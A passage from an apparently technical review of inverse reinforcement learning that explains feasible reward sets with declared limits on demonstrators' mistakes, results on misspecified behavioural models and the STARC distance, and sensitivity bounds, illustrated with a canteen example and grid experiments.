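The next step removed the optimal expert. In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues define a feasible set for one demonstrator whose loss lies in a known range from L to U:

{ r : L ≤ J*(r) − J(r, π) ≤ U }.

With L = 0, this is the set for a declared limit U, and with L = U = 0, the demonstrator is optimal. The loss here is calculated from the start of the task, whereas Poiani and colleagues require the limit to hold from every state.

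A positive L requires the demonstrator to lose something, which rules out constant reward functions because nobody can lose anything under them. In the canteen, it rules out all the reward functions that exact optimality allowed. But to use a positive L, the observer must be sure that the demonstrator makes mistakes of at least a certain size, which may be harder to justify than an upper limit.

Lazzati and colleagues also replace set membership with a graded score. In their example, an expert who can choose between a muffin, a cake and a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward function gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. Exact optimality rejects both because neither makes the muffin the best choice, although the first is nearly right. The score is the expert's loss, so lower is better. The first reward function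 scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. If the observer has declared a range of losses, the score is instead the distance from the loss to the nearest point in that range.

Scoring a proposed reward function is easier than constructing the whole infinite set, because an algorithm needs to estimate only two numbers, the demonstrator's return and the best possible return. Lazzati and colleagues show that scoring can be efficient even with very many states if the rewards and transition probabilities have a suitable linear form. The number of samples their guarantee requires does not depend on L or U.

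To turn scores into decisions, the observer picks a threshold Δ and accepts every reward function that scores Δ or less. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, the accepted reward functions are those with J*(r) − J(r, π) ≤ Δ, the same set that a declared limit of Δ would give. With graded scores, the observer can choose the limit after seeing the scores, but still needs one to give a yes-or-no answer.

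An observer who ranks reward functions with lower scores as more plausible is also assuming that large mistakes are less likely than small ones. A lower score means that the demonstrator makes smaller mistakes under that reward function. In the canteen, a constant reward function scores 0, which is the best possible score. If we write reward functions as (R(A), R(B), R(C)), then (1, 0.5, 0) scores 0.25, while (0, 0.5, 1), which might describe the person who is happiest with C, scores 0.75.

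### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues apply declared limits to a group of demonstrators, such as people who rate language models' answers or robot operators with different levels of skill. None of the demonstrators needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a limit εₖ, and the joint feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every limit.

To write the set down, they describe each policy by its occupancy measure, d(s, a), the share of discounted time the policy spends taking action a in state s. These shares sum to one, so the return multiplied by 1 − γ is Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), the average reward weighted by the shares. In the canteen the occupancy measure is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Their theory also fixes the scale of the reward function by requiring its entries to be non-negative and sum to one.

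A reward function r belongs to the joint set if and only if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s)v(s) − Σ r(s, a) dₖ(s, a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

v(s) − γE[v(s′)] ≥ r(s, a) for every state s and action a

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The second line forces v(s) to be at least the best expected return from state s. The first term in the first line is therefore at least the best possible return overall, so the first line ensures that demonstrator k's loss is at most εₖ. Conversely, if all the limits hold, taking v(s) to be the best expected return satisfies both lines.

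In the canteen, where nothing follows the choice, the conditions require a number v that is at least as large as each of the three rewards and exceeds the demonstrator's average reward by no more than ε. All the conditions are linear in r and v, so they form a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. With 100 states and five actions, the programme has 600 unknowns.

Kim and colleagues start from a target set of reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. The guarantees assume that every demonstrator's loss is within the declared limit under every reward function in this set, a condition they call dataset consistency. The limits must therefore not exclude any reward function the observer is trying to find.

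### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator adds a constraint, so the joint set can shrink or stay the same but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the newcomer's limit is below the newcomer's loss under at least one reward function still in the set:

ε′ < max over r in the current set of [J*(r) − J(r, π′)].

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if ε′ < α/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the newcomer spends elsewhere.

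The proof uses a reward function that gives 1/N to each of the N state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. The earlier demonstrators earn the maximum under it, so their limits cannot exclude it. The newcomer loses α/N by spending a fraction α of the time on other pairs. This loss exceeds ε′, so the new limit excludes the reward function. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on new ones, any limit below 0.004 excludes it. This threshold is small because the rewards must sum to one over all state-action pairs, which makes typical rewards small too.

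### Two routes to the optimal demonstrator's set

A smaller set is useful only if it shrinks towards the right reward functions. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by taking the policy that is optimal under the true reward function and finding its largest loss under any reward function in the joint set. If this loss is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward function in the set. The observer then knows at least as much as someone who had watched a perfect demonstrator, although the set still contains the constant reward function.

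The more straightforward theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. For any such mixture,

gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d and ε are the weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and limits, d* is the optimal occupancy measure, and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them. If someone with a limit of 0.01 takes the best dish 98% of the time and another dish 2% of the time, the difference is 0.04 and the gap is at most 0.05.

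Another theorem requires no near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose that r̃ is a wrong reward function, under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a correct reward function r′ and a demonstrator k for which two things are true. Moving from r′ to r̃ must increase the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k, and demonstrator k's loss under r′ must lie between εₖ − δ and εₖ. We can then split demonstrator k's loss under r̃ into three parts:

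(the optimal policy's loss under r̃) + (the increase in its lead over k) + (k's loss under r′) > δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ.

The loss exceeds the limit, so the joint set excludes r̃. If every wrong reward function has a suitable r′ and demonstrator, the gap is at most δ. Finitely many demonstrators are enough if the same condition also holds for reward functions under which the optimal policy loses exactly δ.

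This result is impressive because it holds even if every demonstrator is quite bad. But without good demonstrators, an observer who wants a precise answer needs precise information about the poor ones. The declared limit must be within δ of the demonstrator's actual loss under r′, so a crude overestimate is no longer enough.

### How the method performs

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry a traveller from one cell to another. An optimal traveller knows the right action at every portal entrance. The demonstrators know only some of the portals and otherwise follow the route that would be best if the portals did not exist.

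In one case, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, who is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal, so adding demonstrators improves coverage but not skill. The researchers recorded 100 journeys of 40 steps for each demonstrator and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps.

They compared the method with a version of maximum entropy IRL in which all the demonstrators share a reward function and each has a noise level fixed in advance. For the comparison, they chose the reward function in the feasible set that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward function, where lower is better.

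| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results are more striking when each demonstrator knows one portal, because none of them is close to optimal. The feasible-set method combines what each demonstrator does well, while the maximum entropy method barely improves.

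The result is partly due to the rule for choosing a reward function. A constant reward function would score a perfect zero on this measure, and only the selection rule keeps the method from returning a constant function. The limit of 0.1 is also loose when rewards sum to one. If no single entry of a reward function exceeds 0.1, no policy can lose more than 0.1, so the reward function fits whatever the demonstrators do. The grid has 2,000 combinations of cell and action, so the average reward is only 0.0005, and many different reward functions meet the limit.

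The experiment used the same declared limit for every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew all 20, and the maximum entropy method used β = 1 for all of them. The experiment therefore does not show how either method's results would change with better or worse information about the demonstrators' skill.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution is a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five artificial demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the other tools' names. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above a solution with one wrong tool name.

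A constant reward function would win half of these comparisons. The feasible-set method won 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, averaging 70.2% across group sizes. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. With five demonstrators, four write the placeholder at any given step, so a method that rewards common choices learns to favour the mistake. The feasible-set method had some advantage because its selection rule compares the demonstrators with a solution made entirely of placeholders, which directly penalises the only mistake they make.

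Kim and colleagues also prove that the maximum entropy method can fail badly in a simple case. Suppose there are only two dishes, A and B. One person takes A 99% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.01. Many others always take B and have a declared limit of 1. Because the rewards sum to one, nobody can lose more than 1, so the B-eaters' limits don't rule out any rewards. The first person's limit implies that B is at most about 0.01 better than A. With enough B-eaters, however, the maximum entropy method gives B a much higher reward than A, whatever noise levels were set beforehand for the first person and the B-eaters.

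The feasible-set method can ignore the majority here only because the observer, by declaring the limits, effectively decided whose choices to trust before looking at them. If we swapped the limits, the same choices would imply that A is at most 0.01 better than B.

### The canteen with a declared limit

The canteen shows how much depends on the size of the limit. To give ε a clear meaning, let the best dish have a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. The demonstrator's loss is then

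1 − 0.6R(A) − 0.3R(B) − 0.1R(C).

Among reward functions on this scale, the loss is smallest when A and B are equally good and C is the worst. The person then gets C 10% of the time, so the loss is 0.1. The set is therefore empty if ε is below 0.1.

With a limit just above 0.1, either A or B can be the only best dish. For example, the rewards (0.99, 1, 0) make B the best and give a loss of 0.106. For C to be the only best dish, the loss must be more than 0.3, because even if A is almost as good as C, the person takes the worst dish, B, 30% of the time. The largest possible loss is 0.9, when C is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

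| Declared limit ε | Reward functions that fit |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None |
| Exactly 0.1 | Only (1, 1, 0) |
| Above 0.1 and below 0.3 | Some with A best and some with B best, but none with C best |
| Exactly 0.3 | C can tie with A for best |
| Above 0.3 and below 0.9 | Some with each dish as the only best one |
| 0.9 or more | All |

On the same scale, the rewards from the noisy-rationality model are approximately (1, 0.61, 0) for every β. Their loss is 0.22, so any limit above that allows them and many other rewards. The bound has this advantage because it does not specify the pattern of mistakes.

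Now suppose that the true reward function is (1, 0.5, 0), under which the demonstrator's loss is 0.25, and that the observer declares a limit of 0.2. The set still contains reward functions, so the observer sees no sign of a mistake. Some of them have A best and B worth at least 0.67, and others have B best and A worth at least 0.83. The observer concludes that A and B are almost equally good, when B is only half as good as A.

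Neither more data from the same person nor data from another demonstrator can correct this. Suppose a colleague with the same tastes always takes A, and the observer correctly declares a limit of zero for this colleague. The joint set then contains only reward functions in which A is best and B is worth at least 0.67. The true reward function is still outside the set because the observer declared the wrong limit for the first person.

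### Why the limit needs a scale

A limit of 0.25 points is meaningful only if we know how many points separate the best dish from the worst. Multiplying every reward by the same small positive number shrinks the demonstrator's loss in proportion but doesn't change the ranking of the dishes. Without a fixed scale, any positive limit therefore allows any dish to be the best. For example, the reward function (0, 0, 0.001) fits a limit of ε = 0.001 because the loss is only 0.0009, even though C is the only dish this person values.

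The sum-to-one scaling that Kim and colleagues use does not solve this problem, because it fixes the total but allows the three rewards to be almost equal. With their experimental limit of 0.1, the canteen set includes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which makes C the best dish and has a loss of 0.09. A smaller limit would still allow rewards that favor C, as long as they were closer together. The constant reward function, a third of a point for each dish, is compatible with any limit.

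Fixing the best dish at 1 and the worst at 0 rules out the constant reward function and makes the limit informative. But it also assumes that the person has a preference, and it makes ε a limit on the loss as a share of the difference between best and worst. Someone who barely minds what they eat may choose carelessly and lose a large share, even though the loss matters little to them. The observer therefore cannot apply a limit from an important decision to a trivial one.

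Kim and colleagues suggest two extra constraints that can exclude uninformative reward functions. The first requires a margin that penalises actions no demonstrator took. It excludes nothing in the canteen example, because the person takes every dish. The second uses knowledge that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a stated amount. If that amount is positive, the constraint excludes constant reward functions, but the observer must also know this minimum difference in performance.

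### How far the method is model-free

Kim and colleagues call their method "model-free" because it does not represent the demonstrators' skill through a probabilistic model, whereas in reinforcement learning the term usually describes an algorithm that does not need a model of the environment. Their claim is correct in the sense they intend, and their set can contain the demonstrator's true reward function whether the demonstrator acts out of habit or optimises with random errors.

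A declared limit on the demonstrator's mistakes is still an assumption about how rational the demonstrator is. It determines which policies a demonstrator with a given reward function might follow, so it is a behavioural model, although a permissive one.

Combining several demonstrators also assumes that they want the same thing. If a vegetarian and a meat-eater use the same canteen, their different choices may both be rational, but a shared reward function makes at least one of them look mistaken. The limits on mistakes would then have to cover differences in taste as well as errors. The same problem could arise with people who rate language models' answers, since they may disagree about what makes an answer good.

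Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter, starting with mild values and lowering them gradually while checking how well the constraints hold and how the learned reward performs on validation data. Under their scaling, though, the observer can never tell from the constraints alone that a limit is too low, because the constant reward function satisfies them even at ε = 0. If the best dish were instead fixed at 1 and the worst at 0, the canteen data would rule out limits below 0.1, but not those between 0.1 and 0.25, which exclude the true reward function (1, 0.5, 0). Validation can help only if the observer has independent evidence of what good behaviour looks like.

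A defender of the method could reply that the observer should declare a generous limit. Raising ε never removes a reward function from the set, so the observer can always err on the side of caution. An exact noise formula offers no equally simple way to do this. That is an advantage, and for a fairly competent demonstrator, a generous limit may make the set only modestly less informative. In the canteen, a limit of 0.29 keeps (1, 0.5, 0) and still rules out C as the best dish.

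Allowing for serious mistakes by the demonstrator makes the set much less informative. For the person who is happiest with C but usually gives in to A, the true reward function might be (0, 0.5, 1), which requires a limit of at least 0.75. At that limit, the set contains every reward function that makes A or B the best dish and excludes only some of those that make C the best.

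## What a wrong behavioural model does to the set

How much the observer should allow for the demonstrator's mistakes depends on how much harm a wrong behavioural model does. If a slightly wrong model always led to only slightly wrong rewards, a simple model would often be good enough.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which wrong models still lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can be. Their 2024 article on partial identifiability brings both approaches into one framework.

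### Data from one model, inference with another

The framework has two behavioural models. The demonstrator has a true reward function, R*, and a model g turns it into behaviour. The observer sees the policy g(R*) but does not know g, and assumes a model f instead. The feasible reward set is then

{ R : f(R) = g(R*) }.

If f and g are the same, the true reward function is in this set. If they differ, f is misspecified and the true reward function may be missing from it.

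An algorithm that assumes f may return any member of the set, and Skalse and Abate do not assume anything about which one it picks. Let d be some measure of the distance between two reward functions, and let t be the largest error we are willing to accept. (The papers write ε for t, but here ε already stands for a limit on mistakes.) They call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all reward functions R₁ and R₂:

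- if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ t;
- if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ t;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are not the same function.

If R₂ is the true reward function, then R₁ in the first condition can be any member of the feasible set, so the condition limits how far any member may lie from R₂. Skalse and Abate write about algorithms that return one reward function, but their guarantee applies to the whole set. It does not require the set to contain the true reward function.

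The condition on f(R₁) = f(R₂) applies the same standard when the model is correct. Without it, f could pass the test merely because g never produces the policies that are ambiguous under f.

The framework treats a behavioural model as a function that assigns one policy to each reward function, whereas a suboptimality bound allows many policies for each. Skalse and Abate suggest handling a demonstrator described by such a bound by requiring f to be robust to every function that picks one of the allowed policies for each reward function. The observer then does not need to know how the demonstrator chooses among them.

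### An empty set, a missing truth and a distant set

A wrong model can damage the set in three ways, and the canteen has an example of each.

A wrong behavioural model can leave the set empty. If the observer assumes that the person always takes the same dish, no reward function produces choices of 60, 30 and 10%, so the observer can tell that the assumption is wrong. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality gets no such warning if the person sometimes takes every dish, because some reward function always fits the choices.

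The set may also omit the true reward function but contain others that are close to it. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and the observer assumes β = 1. The true gaps between the dishes are 0.35 and 0.55 points, but every reward function in the observer's set has gaps of 0.69 and 1.10. The set does not contain the truth, yet it ranks the dishes correctly and gets the relative sizes of the gaps right. (An understated limit ε can have a similar effect: at 0.2, the set omitted the rewards (1, 0.5, 0) but kept (1, 0.67, 0).)

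Finally, the set may contain only reward functions that are far from the truth. For the person who is happiest with C but usually gives in to A, assuming Boltzmann rationality produces a set in which every reward function makes A the best dish and C the worst.

The observer cannot tell from the data whether the set omits the true reward harmlessly or lies far from it, so it is useful to know which kinds of misspecification lead to each result.

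### Which wrong models still give the right answer

In 2023, Skalse and Abate counted an inferred reward function as close enough if it was equivalent to the true one. They used a weaker standard of equivalence, which requires both reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and a stronger one, which requires them to order all policies the same way.

By either standard, exact optimality is not robust to any misspecification. This result concerns a version of the model in which the observer assumes that the demonstrator takes every best action in each state and no others. If the true model differs from this one at all, then for some reward function the demonstrator leaves out a best action or includes a worse one, and the observer infers the wrong optimal policies.

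Assuming Boltzmann rationality works much better. It leads to the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions more often than the others, because the observer treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one. The pattern of the remaining mistakes and the value of β do not matter.

For example, someone with the rewards (1, 0, 0.5) likes A best, then C, then B, but might take B more often than C out of habit. The observer correctly concludes that A is the best dish, but wrongly concludes that C is worse than B. A cook who relied on this to drop the dish people liked least would drop C instead of B.

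The condition on the best actions fails in some realistic cases:

- The person who gives in to A takes the worst dish most often.
- An entropy-maximising traveller may choose a safe but slightly worse route more often, and a Boltzmann-based observer would conclude that it is the better one.
- If two actions are equally good, the demonstrator must take them equally often. Someone who likes A and B equally but usually takes A out of habit violates the condition, although in this case serving A is still a good decision.

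The stronger standard is much harder to meet. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can still infer the full ordering of policies correctly if they are wrong about β, but not under any other misspecification. Two reward functions give the same ordering only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution or multiplication by a positive number. Shaping and redistribution do not change a Boltzmann-rational policy, but multiplying the rewards by a number changes it in the same way as multiplying β by that number. An error in β is therefore the only error that changes the behaviour without changing the inferred ordering. The error may differ from one reward function to another, for instance if people choose more carefully when they care more.

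| Assumed model | When the inferred optimal policies are right | When the whole inferred ordering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only if the model is correct | Not in general, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | If every action has positive probability and the best ones are the most frequent | If the only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | If the only error is in the weight α |

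The requirement that every action has positive probability is probably not a serious obstacle. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action missing from the data as rare rather than impossible.

These results are a good reason to prefer Boltzmann rationality to exact optimality when people make occasional, unsystematic mistakes. They support that choice less when the errors are systematic, as with temptation or false beliefs, because such errors can make a bad action the most common one.

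### A distance between reward functions

Skalse and Abate needed a distance between reward functions to separate small errors from large ones, because equivalence does not do this. Treating each reward function as a list of coordinates and measuring the straight-line distance does not work. By that measure, (1, 0.5, 0) and (100, 50, 0) are far apart, although they rank everything the same way, while (0.001, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001) are very close, although they disagree about which dish is best.

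Their solution, the STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"), removes the irrelevant differences first. It has three steps:

- Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest length, where length is the square root of the sum of squares.
- Divide it by its length, so that the result has length one. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
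- Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is always between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A reward function that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 away from any reward function that does not.

The STARC distance also limits how much an observer can lose by relying on the wrong reward function. If the inferred reward function R rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then moving from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

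U × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × d(R, R*)

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. A matching lower limit ensures that a large distance always corresponds to a real possibility of loss.

In the canteen example, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward, which turns the rewards (1, 0.5, 0) into (0.5, 0, −0.5). Dividing by the length of this vector then gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The same steps turn every member of the Boltzmann set into (0.65, 0.11, −0.75). Half the straight-line distance between the two resulting vectors is 0.06.

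The table compares four people who all choose A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality uses β = 1.

| True rewards for A, B and C | Distance from the Boltzmann set | Distance from the exact-optimality set |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.55, 0), Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5, 0), with another pattern of slips | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0.5), takes B out of habit | 0.56 | 0.5 |
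| (0, 0.5, 1), gives in to A | 0.998 | 0.5 |

Neither set contains the true reward function in any of the four cases, but the Boltzmann set's ranking varies from correct to almost completely reversed. The exact-optimality set is uninformative about all four people, which makes it better than the Boltzmann set for the last person.

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate describe exactly which demonstrators an observer can misjudge safely. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality stays within a distance t of the truth if and only if the demonstrator always behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward function at most t away from the demonstrator's own. An observer who assumes exact optimality again does worse. Once t is small enough, this observer cannot safely misjudge any demonstrator, except when there is one state with two actions, because reward functions with the same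 optimal policies can already be more than t apart.

### Nearly identical behaviour from opposite wants

Skalse and Abate prove that an almost correct model of behaviour always leads to almost correct rewards only if the model gives clearly different policies for clearly different reward functions. Otherwise, a small change in behaviour can make one reward function look like a very different one.

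No continuous model meets this requirement. A model is continuous if a small enough change to the rewards changes the policy only slightly. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous.

A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and rewards (0.03, 0, −0.03) for actions A, B and C takes A about 34.3% of the time, B 33.3% and C 32.3%. Someone with the opposite rewards, (−0.03, 0, 0.03), has the same percentages in reverse order. A change of two percentage points turns the first person's behaviour into the second's, but the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. With smaller rewards, an even smaller change is enough.

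Excluding reward functions with small entries does not help, because the rewards (10.03, 10, 9.97) and (9.97, 10, 10.03) have large entries and lead to the same two policies as before. Sampling error can have the same effect as a wrong model, because it also shifts the observed percentages slightly.

How much this theorem matters in practice depends on how much the choice matters to the person making it. If β really is 1, someone who chooses almost at random hardly cares which dish they get, and a reversed ranking loses them at most 0.06 points per lunch. The STARC distance does not reflect this, because it rescales all rewards to the same length. The theorem matters more if the near-random choices could come from someone who cares a great deal but chooses badly. Small changes are less of a problem when choices are far from random. In the original canteen, moving one percentage point from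 A to C gives 59, 30 and 11%, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

The observer must also know the demonstrator's discount factor and beliefs about what their actions lead to. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so the observer's assumed discount factor will almost certainly be somewhat wrong.

Skalse and Abate use an example with three places, s₀, s₁ and s₂, to show what can go wrong. From s₀, a person can go straight to s₂ or go to s₁ first. Suppose, for example, that going straight gives 1 point, while going to s₁ loses 180 points and going on from there to s₂ gives 200 points one step later.

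The person's discount factor is 0.91, so the detour is worth −180 + 0.91 × 200 = 2 points, one more than going straight. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the detour about 73% of the time. The observer has the right behavioural model except for the discount factor, which they assume is 0.90. The observer's set therefore contains every reward function that makes the detour better by one point at 0.90. The table shows the true reward function and two members of the set.

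| Reward for going straight, going to s₁ and going on to s₂ | Detour's lead at 0.90 | Detour's lead at 0.91 | In the observer's set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −180, 200), the truth | −1 | +1 | No |
| (1, 2, 0) | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| (1, 182, −200) | +1 | −1 | Yes |

The set doesn't reliably rank policies under either the observer's discount factor or the person's own. Under the observer's, all members of the set agree on a ranking, but it is the opposite of the true reward function's. Under the person's, some members agree with the true reward function and others give the opposite ranking.

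The last two reward functions differ only by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.90, which adds 180 points to the first leg of the detour and subtracts 200 from the second. The two changes cancel at that discount factor, because 0.90 × 200 = 180. At 0.91 the subtraction is worth 182 points, so the detour loses two points overall.

A smaller error in the discount factor would not remove the problem, since larger transfers could make up for it. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment where the choice of action affects where the person goes. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no model that is unaffected by shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. These models include exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

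The figure of 0.5 follows from how shaping depends on the discount factor. For any two different discount factors, some reward function is pure shaping under the first but affects the ranking of policies under the second. That reward function and its negative lead to the same behaviour under the first discount factor, but are at distance 1 from each other under the second. An observer who sees that behaviour cannot tell which of the two rewards the demonstrator has, so whatever the observer infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

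The same limit applies to any error in the transition probabilities, this time because of redistribution. In one of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right leads straight right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the opposite rewards for the mirror-image moves to the left. A step to the right is worth 1 point on average under either reward function, so both lead to the same behaviour and the observer cannot tell them apart. But if steps always went straight, the first reward function would favour going right and the second would favour going left.

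These examples depend on specially chosen rewards. In the detour, a penalty of 180 and a reward of 200 almost cancel, so the choice depends on the small difference. An observer could exclude such cases by restricting the possible reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate mention an extreme version in which only a single transition has a reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it may do no harm. But any such restriction adds the assumption that the true reward function satisfies it.

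### How the 2023 and 2024 results fit together

The 2023 and 2024 results for Boltzmann rationality may seem to conflict. In the 2023 results, assuming Boltzmann rationality gave the right optimal policies for a wide range of demonstrators, but in the 2024 results, the assumption was not robust to even the smallest changes in policy.

One reason is that the two results use different standards. For example, with the person who takes B out of habit, the Boltzmann set identifies the best dish correctly but is 0.56 away from the true rewards because it ranks the other two dishes wrongly. The other reason is that the 2023 result covers only demonstrators who take the best actions most often, while the 2024 result considers every small change in behaviour, including changes that make a slightly worse action the most common one.

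In their longer article, Skalse and Abate show that equivalence is the special case where the STARC distance is zero. A model that preserves the full ordering of policies under some misspecification is robust to it at distance zero, and so at every larger distance. The 2023 result about β carries over. If the canteen customer's β were ten times as large, they would take A 99.9% of the time instead of 60%, and the inferred ranking would still be right. But for someone who is almost indifferent, a shift of two percentage points can reverse the ranking. The size of a demonstrator's departure from the assumed model is therefore a poor guide to the error in the inferred reward.

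Skalse and Abate also explain why we should expect many other models to tolerate errors in β. If a continuous model's policy did not depend on the scale of the rewards, it would be the same for every reward function. We could shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the policy, so the policy would have to be the one for zero reward. The policy in a useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale, even though scale does not affect the ranking of policies. An observer can be wrong about how the policy depends on scale and still infer the right ranking.

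In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to the wrong optimal policies, but they presumed that a small error would lead to policies similar to the correct ones. The 2024 results show that a small error does not guarantee this.

### When the error in the reward stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their setting, one or more numbers θ describe the reward function, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions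 differ.

Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously. For any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in one very narrow interval. A recorded action in that interval is therefore strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, but an observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality will not infer this. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator would have to deviate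 from the model at exactly the actions that the observer happens to record.

Their main result is that the error stays in proportion if both the true and the assumed model are strongly log-concave:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the models.

The average covers only the states that the demonstrator visits under the true reward. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, but they also give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

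They then limit the divergence that results from particular mistakes. If the demonstrator and the observer use discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, there are A actions and no reward exceeds M in size, then the divergence is at most

2AM × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

Halving the difference between the discount factors roughly halves this limit, but the limit can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 11, while the divergence between the canteen customer and someone who picks dishes completely at random is only 0.2. A similar formula covers false beliefs about transition probabilities.

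### Experiments with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the behavioural model cause large errors in the inferred reward in practice. In one set of experiments, a simulated person moves around a grid with lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point worth 1 point, and an observer infers the value of the goal. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimate this chance, and others are too short-sighted. In all three versions of the grid, small divergences between the assumed and true models came with small errors in the inferred value.

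The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer has to infer where the pad is. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

In the last experiment, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of near-optimal play and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model got closer to how people played, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sign of sudden large errors.

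This is useful evidence that improving a behavioural model can improve the inferred reward, but it does not show how an observer would get a good model of people whose goals are unknown. The researchers could see which actions were mistakes because they knew where the pad was.

### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis measures reward errors by straight-line distance, which can be small even when two reward functions rank policies in opposite ways. They also object that it assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They find strong log-concavity hard to interpret, since Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds.

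The detour example shows how both groups can be right. Suppose the observer knows that going to s₁ loses 180 points and that going on from there gains 200, so only the reward for going straight is unknown. With the wrong discount factor, they infer a reward of −1 instead of 1. This error of 2 points equals the error in the discount factor, 0.01, multiplied by 200. Halving the error in the discount factor would halve the error in the reward, as Hong and colleagues would expect.

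The ranking can still be wrong. At a discount factor of 0.90, going straight is better than the detour under the true reward but worse under the inferred one. An error of 2 is small on a scale of hundreds, but it is large compared with the difference between the two routes.

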